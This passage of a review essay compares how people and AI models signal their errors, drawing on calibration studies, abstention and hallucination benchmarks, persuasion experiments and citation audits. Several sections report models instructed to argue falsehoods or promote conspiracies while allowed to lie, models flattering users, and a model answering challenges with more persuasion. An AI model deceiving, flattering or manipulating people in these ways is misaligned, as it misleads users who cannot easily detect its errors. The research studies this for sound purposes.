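| University | 0.52 | 0.52–0.58 | 0.57 | 0.53–0.57 |

Pooling different people's answers puts people at a disadvantage, because one person may say "60 percent" where another with the same degree of doubt says "90 percent". This makes it harder to distinguish each person's surer answers from their less sure ones. Runs of a single model probably use the scale more consistently. In the pooled comparisons, models did better than people in six cases and about as well in eight. In the comparisons that kept each person's answers separate, models did better in four, about as well in six and worse in four. The separate figures are the better guide for someone who has one adviser and has learned how that adviser expresses confidence.

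On the trivia questions, people's confidence did not distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones (their pooled AUROC was exactly at chance), while ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet all did somewhat better. The human result may reflect the choice of questions more than any lack of self-knowledge, so it is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that only people signal their errors. People got 11.52 of the 22 questions right, and guessing would get 11 right on average. Someone who is guessing can't be surer of the lucky guesses than of the unlucky ones. Sonnet got 16 right, so it evidently knew something about the subject and had some basis for being more confident in certain answers.

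Knowledge doesn't guarantee resolution, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the university questions, Sonnet got 19.28 out of 30 right, well ahead of everyone else, and it estimated its own total most accurately. But its pooled AUROC was only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. A user could have trusted Sonnet's estimate of its total, but its confidence in each answer would have given little help in deciding which ones to check.

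Across the five studies, models were better calibrated than people in 13 of 24 comparisons, about equal in four and worse in seven. Cash and colleagues conclude that the models' confidence was about as accurate as people's, perhaps slightly more so. They acknowledge that repeated runs of one model are not independent as different people are. A hundred runs on the same 22 questions can make a result look very precise without showing whether it would hold for other questions.

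The studies also asked directly for confidence levels, whereas Schneier and Sanders were writing about signs that people give unprompted, such as saying "I think" mid-sentence. A chatbot that says "60 percent" when a researcher asks for a number might not express any uncertainty to an ordinary user. The results are therefore evidence against the claim that models can't give warning signs, but they don't show how often those signs appear in ordinary answers.

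### Nine questions about COVID-19

Claessens, Claessens and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about models in *Beyond Mankind, Self-Illusion and Medical Expertise of Artificial Intelligence*. In the spring of 2020, members of the group had asked more than 2,000 people in Monaco nine questions about the new coronavirus and had them rate their confidence from 1 to 10. In January 2026, the group asked DeepSeek v3.1, Mistral Large 2 and ChatGPT-5 the same questions, telling them to answer as if it were the spring of 2020 in France.

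The models got 22 of 27 answers right, or 81 percent, compared with 35 percent for the people. All five wrong answers came with a confidence of 7 or 8. The models' published confidence ratings average 7.7 for right answers and 7.4 for wrong ones. People who answered correctly gave an average rating of 5.2, compared with 4.3 for those who answered incorrectly. On eight of the nine questions, the people who were right were more confident than the people who were wrong.

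This looks like the pattern that Schneier and Sanders describe, in which people's confidence drops a little when they are wrong and a model's hardly changes. But the two gaps measure different things. The human gap is between people who got a question right and other people who got it wrong, so it shows how far a listener should prefer the more confident of two speakers. The model gap is between one model's right and wrong answers to different questions. The published averages don't show whether any one person in Monaco was less confident about her own mistakes.

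There were only five wrong answers in total, so rating one or two of them differently would change the result. All three models got the ninth question wrong, so the five errors are not independent.

Claessens and colleagues acknowledge that the models had the benefit of hindsight, because their training included material from after 2020. The accuracy comparison is therefore unfair to the people in Monaco, who had to judge while the science was still unsettled. The models were also instructed to imagine 2020, so a model that confidently overstates a danger might be wrong about the virus or might be imitating what people confidently believed that spring, and the scoring counts both as the same error.

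The models' confidence varied by question. All three gave their lowest confidence rating, 5 or 6, to the fourth question, which only 18 percent of people had answered correctly. People were also unsure about it. The models were most confident about the fifth question, which they rated 9 or 10, but people were least confident about that one. The models answered both questions correctly, so their low confidence on the fourth did not indicate an error.

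### Comparisons with specialists are few

None of these participants answered as specialists. Cash and colleagues say that they compared average people with the best models, since companies don't release their worst ones, and that testing experts might be fairer. Few studies put the same questions to practising specialists and current models and record how confident both are. Most conclusions about specialists therefore come from comparing separate studies.

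In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 655 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, along with two rewordings of each. The models had to divide 100 percent among the four options. On average, they put 76.1 percent on their chosen option when they were right and 74.4 percent when they were wrong. The gap was widest for Llama-3-70B, at about six percentage points, and GPT-4o, at just over five. One small model, Qwen2-7B, was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

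The weaker models tended to be more confident. GPT-4o was underconfident, getting 74 percent right with an average confidence of 63 percent, while Qwen2-7B was overconfident, getting 46 percent right with an average confidence of 76 percent.

Omar and colleagues report that an earlier study by Katz and others compared GPT-4 with physicians on the original questions and found that GPT-4 did better in psychiatry and about as well in internal medicine and general surgery. Omar and colleagues did not collect confidence ratings from doctors. The closest human ratings come from the French doctors who judged headache cases. They were typically four points more confident when right than when wrong, a larger gap than the average model's but smaller than those of the best two models. This comparison is rough because the French doctors chose between two options on a scale that began at 50 percent, so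 four points is a larger share of their scale than of one that begins at zero. The comparison shows no sign of a large difference between doctors and the better models of that period, and all the models in it are now old.

### Declining to answer

A model can also warn its user by declining to answer, and developers have made much more visible progress on this since 2025. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests models with questions built from a database of linked facts. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described the subject accurately in 38.8 percent of cases. Gemma hallucinated in 58.7 percent and Llama in only 30 percent, because Llama declined most of the remaining questions and Gemma almost never declined. If the two models knew about the same amount, Llama was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions,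 which *KGHaluBench* treats as a serious loss of usefulness.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, all generated automatically from academic and industry sources. The paper that introduced it, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), defines the main score as

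score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Scores run from −100 for a model that is always wrong to 100 for one that is always right. Partly right answers and refusals count as zero. This scoring rewards a model for answering whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. Many people would want a lawyer or doctor to be much surer than that before speaking without a caveat.

Scores rose quickly. The best model in the original paper, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro then reached 13, when only four of 40 models scored above zero. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the company's page with 33, and by September Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* showed GPT-6 Astra at 44.

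Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by all the answers that were not fully right, including refusals:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give a right one, not what share of all its answers are false. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. By the definition, it declined or gave a partly right answer on nearly every question it did not get right, which makes it safe but doesn't show that it can answer any of the questions correctly.

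High accuracy did not always come with a low rate of guessing. When the test began, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Grok 4 was the most accurate model, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28 percent, less than a third of the rate for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the Artificial Analysis page, 57 percent, but a score of 20. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so GPT-5.5 answered 37 percent of the questions wrongly. That is about 86 percent of the questions it didn't get right, which means it rarely declined to answer.

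Two of the leading models on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* differ sharply in how they handle gaps in their knowledge. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the new scores can't be compared with earlier ones. The published figures are enough to work out the rest of this table, apart from small rounding errors.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
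|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Score | 54 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers either right or wrong | 7% | 24% |

Fable gives more correct answers than Carbon, but about one in four of its answers is wrong, compared with about one in 14 of Carbon's. Users who can easily check each answer might prefer Fable, but others would do better with Carbon. A third model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of 4 percent.

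These results are evidence against the idea that models cannot sense the limits of their knowledge. If Carbon had declined questions at random, it would have withheld right and wrong answers at the same rate, and it could hardly have kept its errors to one in 14 on questions chosen to be difficult. Fable, a leading model of the same period, still fits much of the older description. Part of the difference may come from what each developer chose to train for, since grading often rewards a guess. Only models were scored, so the results can't show whether a human specialist would decline at the right moments more often than Carbon on the same questions.

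### Confidence on very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam measures stated confidence instead of refusals. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, helped to write its 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. A model must answer each question and say how confident it is. As Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* explains, the organisers then calculate a root-mean-square calibration error. They sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They square the gaps, average them with more weight on the larger groups, and take the square root:

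calibration error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (confidence_b − accuracy_b)² )

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If a model states 90 percent confidence in every answer and gets 40 percent right, its calibration error is 50 percentage points.

When the test first appeared, models got fewer than 10 percent of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80. By the autumn of 2026, the top model on the leaderboard got 54.8 percent right and had a calibration error of 39. Calibration errors were published for nine of the ten highest-scoring models and ranged from 20 to 57.

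Accuracy alone does not explain that range. Two models near the top got almost the same share of questions right, but one had a calibration error of 20 and the other 51. The first got 46.50 percent right. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the second, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 46.44 percent. A model with about that accuracy would have an error of about 51 if it claimed to be about 97 percent sure of every answer, and about 20 if it claimed to be about 66 percent sure.

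The organisers sent a contributor's question to human review only if several leading models failed it, which makes models look worse. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model assigns 80 percent confidence to its answers on 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. On a test containing only those 200, it would appear to be 80 percent sure and never right. This bias is strongest for the models used to screen the questions. It probably affects later models less, though they may make some of the same mistakes. Tests of doctors on unusually difficult cases have a similar problem.

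Calibration error also doesn't measure resolution, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Models now overstate their confidence on very hard questions by less than they did when the test began, but their wrong answers may be no easier to find.

### Whether models fail where people do

Schneier and Sanders expect a model's errors to be spread evenly across subjects. If the model instead made more errors on questions that people find hard, users could use their own sense of difficulty to decide which answers to check first.

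Cash and colleagues compared people and models item by item. On the sketches, ChatGPT's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlations were 0.88 for confidence and 0.91 for overconfidence, so the sketches that misled people also misled ChatGPT. Gemini's accuracy correlated less closely with people's, at 0.52. On the university questions, the correlations in accuracy between people and the four models ranged from 0.50 to 0.71. People and models may have relied on the same general beliefs about athletes and engineering students, and gone wrong where those beliefs didn't fit this university.

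On the trivia questions, by contrast, the correlations between people's accuracy and the models' were between 0.05 and 0.21, and none was statistically significant. With 22 questions, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.42 to be significant. People were also close to guessing on this task, which left little real difference in difficulty between questions for the models' accuracy to match. The result is compatible with no relationship or a modest one.

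Models generally make more errors on harder questions. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave three models questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. In physics, GPT-4o answered 72 percent of the high-school questions correctly, 67 percent of the college questions and 43 percent of the expert questions. The decline was less consistent elsewhere, and models sometimes did better on college questions than on high-school ones. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, got 49 percent in high-school physics and 52 percent in college physics.

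As questions got harder, the models' confidence fell much less than their accuracy. Xu and colleagues report calibration errors rather than average confidence, but if GPT-4o was overconfident throughout, adding its calibration error to its accuracy at each level gives its average confidence. On that assumption, its confidence fell from about 93 percent on high-school physics to 87 percent on expert physics, while its accuracy fell by 29 points. The other two models show much the same pattern. People's confidence also changes too little with difficulty, so they underestimate themselves on easy tasks and overestimate themselves on hard ones, but Xu and colleagues found that models' confidence changed even less. Their human figures came from an experiment published in 2008 that used different questions, so the comparison is loose.

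The same researchers also showed a model ten questions, asked how many it could answer correctly, and collected its answers in a separate exchange. With this method, GPT-4o's calibration error on expert physics fell from 43 to 21 points. This fits the finding that ChatGPT and Gemini gave higher estimates of their performance after a task than before it. Producing an answer may raise a model's confidence. Confidence also depended on the assigned role. Models told to consider an expert reported higher confidence than those told to consider a layman, though accuracy was similar.

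In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that several families of models failed more often on tasks that people considered harder, but that none was reliable across any range of easy tasks. Gemini 1.5 Flash's failure on the sketches that year is an example of failure on an easy task. They also found that larger and more heavily trained versions avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. The abstention scores of 2026 show that this trend was not inevitable, since Gemini 4 Carbon is far more capable than those models and readily declines to answer. But the scores don't show whether models have become reliable on easy tasks, because they come from a benchmark of difficult questions.

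Models do express less confidence when questions are much harder. Scale AI noted in April 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning models were less confident on Humanity's Last Exam than on a set of school arithmetic problems. It also noted that rewording the request for a confidence figure could change a model's calibration.

Models also tended to get the same questions right and wrong as one another. On the trivia questions, accuracy was correlated at 0.41 to 0.82 between most pairs of models, even those from different companies, while the correlations with people were negligible. A user who checks a doubtful answer with a second model is therefore not getting a fully independent opinion. A person's answers on that test would have been more independent, but people were right only about half the time.

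## Whether listeners and readers can tell

An error cue protects people only if they notice it and act on it. The French doctors who judged headache cases were slightly less confident when they were wrong, but a patient could use that difference only if it showed in the doctor's words or delivery. Psychologists have tested how audiences respond to hesitant voices, overconfident advisers and mistaken witnesses, and more recently to chatbots. Many of the chatbot experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they can show that people believe a model's false statements, but not whether people would have been more careful with a colleague's.

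### Doubt in a speaker's voice

In 1995, the psychologists Susan Brennan and Maurice Williams published experiments in which people answered general-knowledge questions aloud and others listened to recordings. Speakers who felt unsure tended to pause for longer, say "um" and let their pitch rise at the end, as if asking a question. Listeners picked up on these signs. They thought a speaker was less likely to know an answer that came after a long pause, but they took a long pause before "I don't know" as a sign that the speaker almost knew the answer.

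These listeners were judging how sure the speaker felt, which is only a rough guide to whether the answer was right. Someone certain of a false date has no reason to pause before saying it. In a 2021 study, Louise Goupil and Jean-Julien Aucouturier had a computer classify people's spoken reports from a perception task as right or wrong by their sound alone. It was correct at most 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

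Human listeners are similarly unreliable at detecting lies. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled studies with more than 24,000 judges, who correctly judged whether a statement was a lie or the truth 54 percent of the time on average. Sincere mistakes are probably no easier to detect, since a person who believes what she is saying has nothing to conceal.

Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, found that people judge a speaker's certainty and honesty from the same features of the voice. An expert who expresses honest doubt may therefore seem less truthful than one who is confidently wrong.

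### Confident speakers and a meaningless lecture

In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly reported hiring an actor to lecture as "Dr Myron L. Fox", a supposed authority on applying game theory to the education of doctors. They coached him to fill the talk with invented words, contradictions and irrelevant references, and to deliver it with warmth and humour. Fifty-five psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators saw the lecture in person or on video. Most of their ratings were favourable, and one of them claimed to have read Dr Fox's publications.

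The Dr Fox lecture is better evidence that audiences like a good performance than that they believe nonsense. Critics objected that the researchers had no genuine lecture for comparison and never tested what anyone had learned. Later experiments varied delivery and content separately. A 1982 review of them by Philip Abrami and colleagues found that a lecturer's expressiveness had a large effect on ratings and a small one on test scores, while content had the opposite pattern. In 2014, Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original video to new groups of students, who enjoyed it but did not generally believe that they had learned anything.

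People favour confident advisers. In 2004, Paul Price and Eric Stone had people evaluate two hypothetical financial advisers who gave probabilities that stocks would rise. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser to the more moderate one and to think he knew more. Price and Stone called this a confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that treats confidence as a sign of knowledge. It works only if more confident advisers are right more often, which was not true of the doctors in the headache study.

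Confident speakers can lose credibility when listeners learn they made a mistake. In 2007, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked mock jurors to evaluate two witnesses who both got a minor detail wrong. One had been certain of everything, while the other had admitted doubt about that detail. After learning of the error, the jurors found the witness who had admitted doubt more credible. This gives human experts a reason to hedge only if they expect someone to discover their mistakes, and the hair examiners who testified for the FBI rarely faced that risk.

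### When people bluff

John Petrocelli studied bullshitting, by which he meant talking with little regard for evidence. It overlaps with bluffing. In experiments published in 2018, people did it more when they felt obliged to have an opinion and when they expected to get away with it. The essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* would predict this result. Professionals often work under both conditions. For example, a client expects a lawyer to have a view and usually can't judge whether it is sound.

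Some people are also good at inventing convincing explanations. In 2021, Martin Turpin and colleagues reported two studies with 1,017 people in which participants wrote explanations of concepts, some of which did not exist. Those whose invented explanations seemed more satisfying and accurate scored higher on intelligence tests, and other people judged them to be more intelligent. A fluent explanation is therefore some evidence that the speaker is intelligent, but an intelligent speaker may not know the subject.

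### Wrong answers from a model

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how people respond to a model's real hallucinations. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, because their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all such questions wrong. Only some participants could consult the model, but all could decline to answer.

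One experiment, with 843 people, also tested whether money would make them more careful. Half earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. The last column below is the remainder after subtracting the first two.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
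| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Under the payment rule, the average participant would have lost about 36 cents with the AI and 3 cents without it. A participant who declined all six questions would have lost nothing.

Across the three experiments that reported accuracy, access to the model cut correct answers from 27.5 to 9.2 percent when no money was involved. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, also without payment. People did much the same whether the model's answer appeared automatically or they had to ask for it.

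Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had picked the questions to make the model answer wrongly. Someone who has usually found chatbots right has a reason to trust one over a vague memory of a film. The more capable models the researchers checked were also often correct on all but the hardest question. The experiments do show that people could not tell the answers were false just by reading them.

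None of these experiments had a human adviser, so they can't show whether a confident film enthusiast would have had the same effect. Marcoccia and colleagues point to older research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view. People in those studies had usually formed their own estimate first, whereas many of those asked about the turtle probably had none.

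In a 2025 paper, Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own internal confidence. Readers overestimated the model's accuracy, and they distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones less well than its internal confidence did. Longer explanations were no more accurate but made readers more confident. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express doubt where the model's internal confidence was low, both gaps shrank. The model's internal confidence was therefore a usable warning sign that its ordinary prose did not convey. The study did not include a human adviser, and a specialist's written opinion might convey her doubts just as poorly.

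Smaller changes in style also affect trust. Aalborg University describes an experiment in which 24 people used a chatbot that expressed varying degrees of certainty. They rated confident answers as more credible, though some became suspicious when the chatbot seemed too sure and could not support what it said. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". Neither account mentions a human adviser.

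False arguments can be as persuasive as true ones when a model sets out to persuade. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it and was allowed to lie. The truth had no consistent advantage, though arguments against the conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, so its success had depended partly on inaccurate claims that its audience failed to reject. This study, too, compared models arguing opposite sides and did not compare models with people.

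### Human and AI advisers compared

Three groups of researchers have put people and models in the same role. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with a partner who tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either a person paid for succeeding or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The quiz takers earned money for right answers and knew their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

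Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. In the last of their four experiments, people seeking advice talked to either GPT-5 or another participant and learned the correct answer after each conversation. The figures below are from the final question, on which the adviser always argued against the person's original answer.

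| Study | Adviser | Followed when the adviser was right | Followed when the adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Human | 85% | 35% |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 46% |
| Jones and colleagues | Human | 65% | 33% |
| Jones and colleagues | GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |

The two studies are not directly comparable, because many of the quiz takers in the first would have chosen the right answer anyway, while everyone in the second had started with the opposite view. But in both studies, people resisted wrong advice more often than right advice, and they resisted wrong advice better when it came from a person. The drop from the first column to the second is 50 points for humans and 43 for Claude in the first study, and 32 points for humans and 15 for GPT-5 in the second. Jones and colleagues found that the difference between their two advisers could be due to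 chance (p = 0.27).

These advisers were arguing for an answer the researchers had assigned, so a human who argued for a wrong answer often didn't believe it, whereas confabulation and misjudgement are sincere. Jones and colleagues had recorded each human adviser's own answer beforehand, so the sincere arguments can be separated from the insincere ones. When advisers argued against their own answer, they won 74 percent of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26 percent if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, they won 56 percent of the time if it was true and 43 percent if it was false.

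So audiences were much better at resisting falsehoods that the adviser had not originally believed. With sincere human advisers, the drop from true to false claims was only 13 points, close to GPT-5's 15. This is probably the most relevant human result for comparing a model with a mistaken specialist, but it rests on only 123 final conversations divided four ways. The evidence for the pattern in those conversations was borderline (p = 0.051), though the pattern also appeared across all the questions on which adviser and advisee disagreed.

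Even when Jones and colleagues assigned them the true answer, the human advisers made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with 4.8 percent for GPT-5. One wrote that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, and another wrote that helium lets a balloon defy gravity. The researchers could not tell whether these were honest mistakes or attempts to sound convincing, so some may have been confabulations and others bluffs. They had a language model label the statements, after checking that it agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

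GPT-5's errors in these conversations were usually a wrong detail in an otherwise correct argument. Almost half came from a single question, on whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. GPT-5 repeatedly gave the wrong height for Everest at that scale, for example about 0.15 millimetres instead of around 0.04. The human advisers' false statements covered a wide range of questions. These advisers were members of the public writing about unfamiliar subjects, so the 35 percent is weak evidence about a physicist explaining physics.

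Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used much stronger human opponents. In one experiment, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, tried to change British people's views on policy questions. The debaters had helped choose the questions and had spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. Compared with an ordinary conversation about something else, the debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI was also more persuasive than members of the public and professional canvassers.

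The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut the AI's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Among the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims changed more minds.

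Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims with an automated system that searched the web. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human groups, and others were far less accurate. Readers barely noticed these differences. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and readers' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship. Readers' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Mistakes by the automated checker would weaken any real correlation, so readers may have been slightly better at detecting inaccuracy than the figure suggests.

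Researchers disagree about whether models are more persuasive than people because they sound more certain. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude persuaded people because it expressed more conviction than humans did. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI used fewer emphatic words than people, and that differences in such wording did not explain its advantage. Their study used newer models and tested political opinions instead of quiz answers, so both findings could be right. AI did use fewer hedges than people in the political conversations, which fits the claim that a model's prose contains fewer signs of doubt. But the AI was told to persuade, and a skilled human advocate would leave out the hedges too.

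### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

A reader who can't judge a single answer might still learn over time which adviser to trust. Jones and colleagues tested this with 420 psychology students. Of these, 203 had four conversations with an AI assistant that was either always right or always wrong. In a fifth conversation, the assistant argued against the correct answer that the student had been most confident about. The students' average confidence in those answers was 95 percent. The other students saw only the assistant's answer to each question. The table covers the students who had conversations.

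| | Persuaded after four right answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Student learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Student did not learn the correct answer | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers became much more wary of the bad assistant. Those who did not learn them trusted it at least as much as the good one, though the difference between 38 and 48 percent was not statistically significant. They often rejected a false argument but did not treat it as a reason to doubt the next one. In the earlier conversations without feedback, the assistant won 81 percent of the time when it argued for the truth and 48 percent when it argued for a false answer.

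This result weakens one of the protections Schneier and Sanders describe, the clustering of human errors. The assistant's errors clustered as tightly as possible, but the students still didn't benefit until someone else told them the right answers. The experiment had no human adviser, so people might respond more strongly to a bad argument from a colleague.

A good record also made the assistant's next falsehood more persuasive. The assistant talked two-thirds of the students who had seen that record out of a correct answer they had been almost sure of. In the later experiment with human advisers, GPT-5 won 90 percent of final conversations if it had been right every time before and 55 percent if it had been right half the time. Human advisers won 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may regard a machine's behaviour as more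 consistent than a person's, or that the human advisers explained even correct answers too poorly to earn trust. Under either explanation, a model that is usually right could leave its users less prepared for its rare errors.

### Cues that survive in writing

In all the experiments that compared human and AI advisers, both gave their advice in typed text. Participants couldn't hear a pause or a rising tone, so these cues can't explain why they were better at resisting wrong advice from humans. A client who reads a lawyer's edited opinion can't hear these cues either, so part of the contrast Schneier and Sanders draw is between speech and writing.

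One cue that remained in text was a poor argument. When the assistant only stated an answer, students could not tell true from false. Without feedback, 32 percent accepted false answers and 25 percent accepted true ones. They could tell the difference only when the assistant had to argue for its answer. Human advisers who knew little physics may have given themselves away in the same way. This cue depends on the writer's lack of skill, so it should be weaker when the writer is a practised advocate or a capable model. The people in Turpin's studies who wrote the most satisfying false explanations would also have been the hardest to catch.

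Length and detail are much less reliable. When a detailed memorandum took a specialist several days to write, the detail was at least evidence of work. A model can produce as much detail in seconds, whether or not the detail has any basis. Yet Steyvers found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that making more claims changed more people's minds. Flattery is also a poor guide. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, people were more likely to give in to a model that flattered them.

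Readers can challenge a doubtful statement and see how the writer responds. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, a Harvard study found that when professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose a model's mistakes, it responded with more persuasion, including flattery. Axios gives no figures and mentions no comparison with human colleagues, who can also be stubborn about their mistakes. By contrast, most of the models Wu tested usually abandoned their choice under pressure. Because a model may defend a false answer or give up a correct one, its reaction to a challenge is weak evidence of whether it was right.

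People also consider the source. They might trust a cardiologist on heart disease but not on tax law. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys people's strategies for judging familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new problem for those strategies. A chatbot answers questions about heart disease and tax law under the same name and in much the same style, so readers can't tell from its credentials or tone where its knowledge ends.

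If Kalai and colleagues are right that models are more likely to invent facts about obscure subjects, readers can still treat obscurity as a warning. Several of the film questions were obscure in this way, since few people would expect much to be written about the colour of a cartoon turtle. Yet participants who could consult the model declined to answer at most 8 percent of the time in each of the five experiments, even when a wrong answer cost them money.

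## Errors counted in finished documents

In most of the experiments on audiences, people had to judge a claim without seeing its source. An auditor who has the source can check the claim directly. Researchers have audited journal articles, hospital summaries and legal research, all of which both people and models now produce. They look for omissions of important information, distortions of what a source contains, and inventions that have no source.

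### Claims that the cited source does not support

Medical journals have the longest record of checks on citation accuracy. Since the 1980s, researchers have sampled published articles, looked up the works they cite, and checked whether each work supports the claim attached to it. They call a mismatch a quotation error even when the author was paraphrasing. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 of these studies, covering about 32,000 quotations, and estimated that 16.9 percent of quotations were wrong and 8.0 percent were seriously wrong, which usually meant that the source did not support the claim at all.

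In one early audit, researchers found a claim that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, cited to sources that never mentioned the condition. They also found minor errors, such as a reference to "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The 16.9 percent figure also includes cases where authors credited a finding to a review article instead of the original research, which is poor practice but not necessarily a false statement. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) excluded those cases and found an error rate of 14.5 percent. About two-thirds of those errors were serious, so about 9 percent of all quotations were seriously wrong, which is close to the newer estimate.

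People almost certainly made all but a few of these errors without AI, because the quotations date from 1984 to 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. The error rate showed no trend over those four decades, but it varied widely between studies. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could find a rate anywhere from 5 to 46 percent. Some of the variation comes from method. The average error rate was 12.7 percent in the 22 studies where Baethge and Jergas had to estimate how many quotations the researchers had checked, and 21.5 percent in the other 24.

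The closest AI equivalent is a deep research system, which searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises results from a benchmark of 100 doctoral-level research tasks. The cited page supported the claim 78 percent of the time for OpenAI Deep Research and 94 percent for Claude with web search. Between 6 and 22 percent of citations therefore failed, and the total and serious error rates for medical authors both fall within that range.

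This comparison is loose because the AI systems date from 2025, they cited web pages on many subjects instead of medical papers, and the benchmark used a language model as the judge. The error rate also depends on whether one counts citations or statements. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a method for auditing such systems, counts each pairing of a statement with a source as one citation. In its worked example, three of the seven citations fail (43 percent), but two of the six cited statements have no supporting source (33 percent).

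On a different benchmark of 100 tasks, drawn from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored only 65 percent for citation quality. This score comes from a grading scheme and isn't the share of citations that were correct, so it can't be compared with the medical figures. Both sets of audits provide little information about missing citations. Baethge and Jergas note that none of their 46 studies counted claims that should have had a source and didn't. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a test of three open-source systems that starts by deciding whether each sampled sentence needs a citation, so it could count missing citations.

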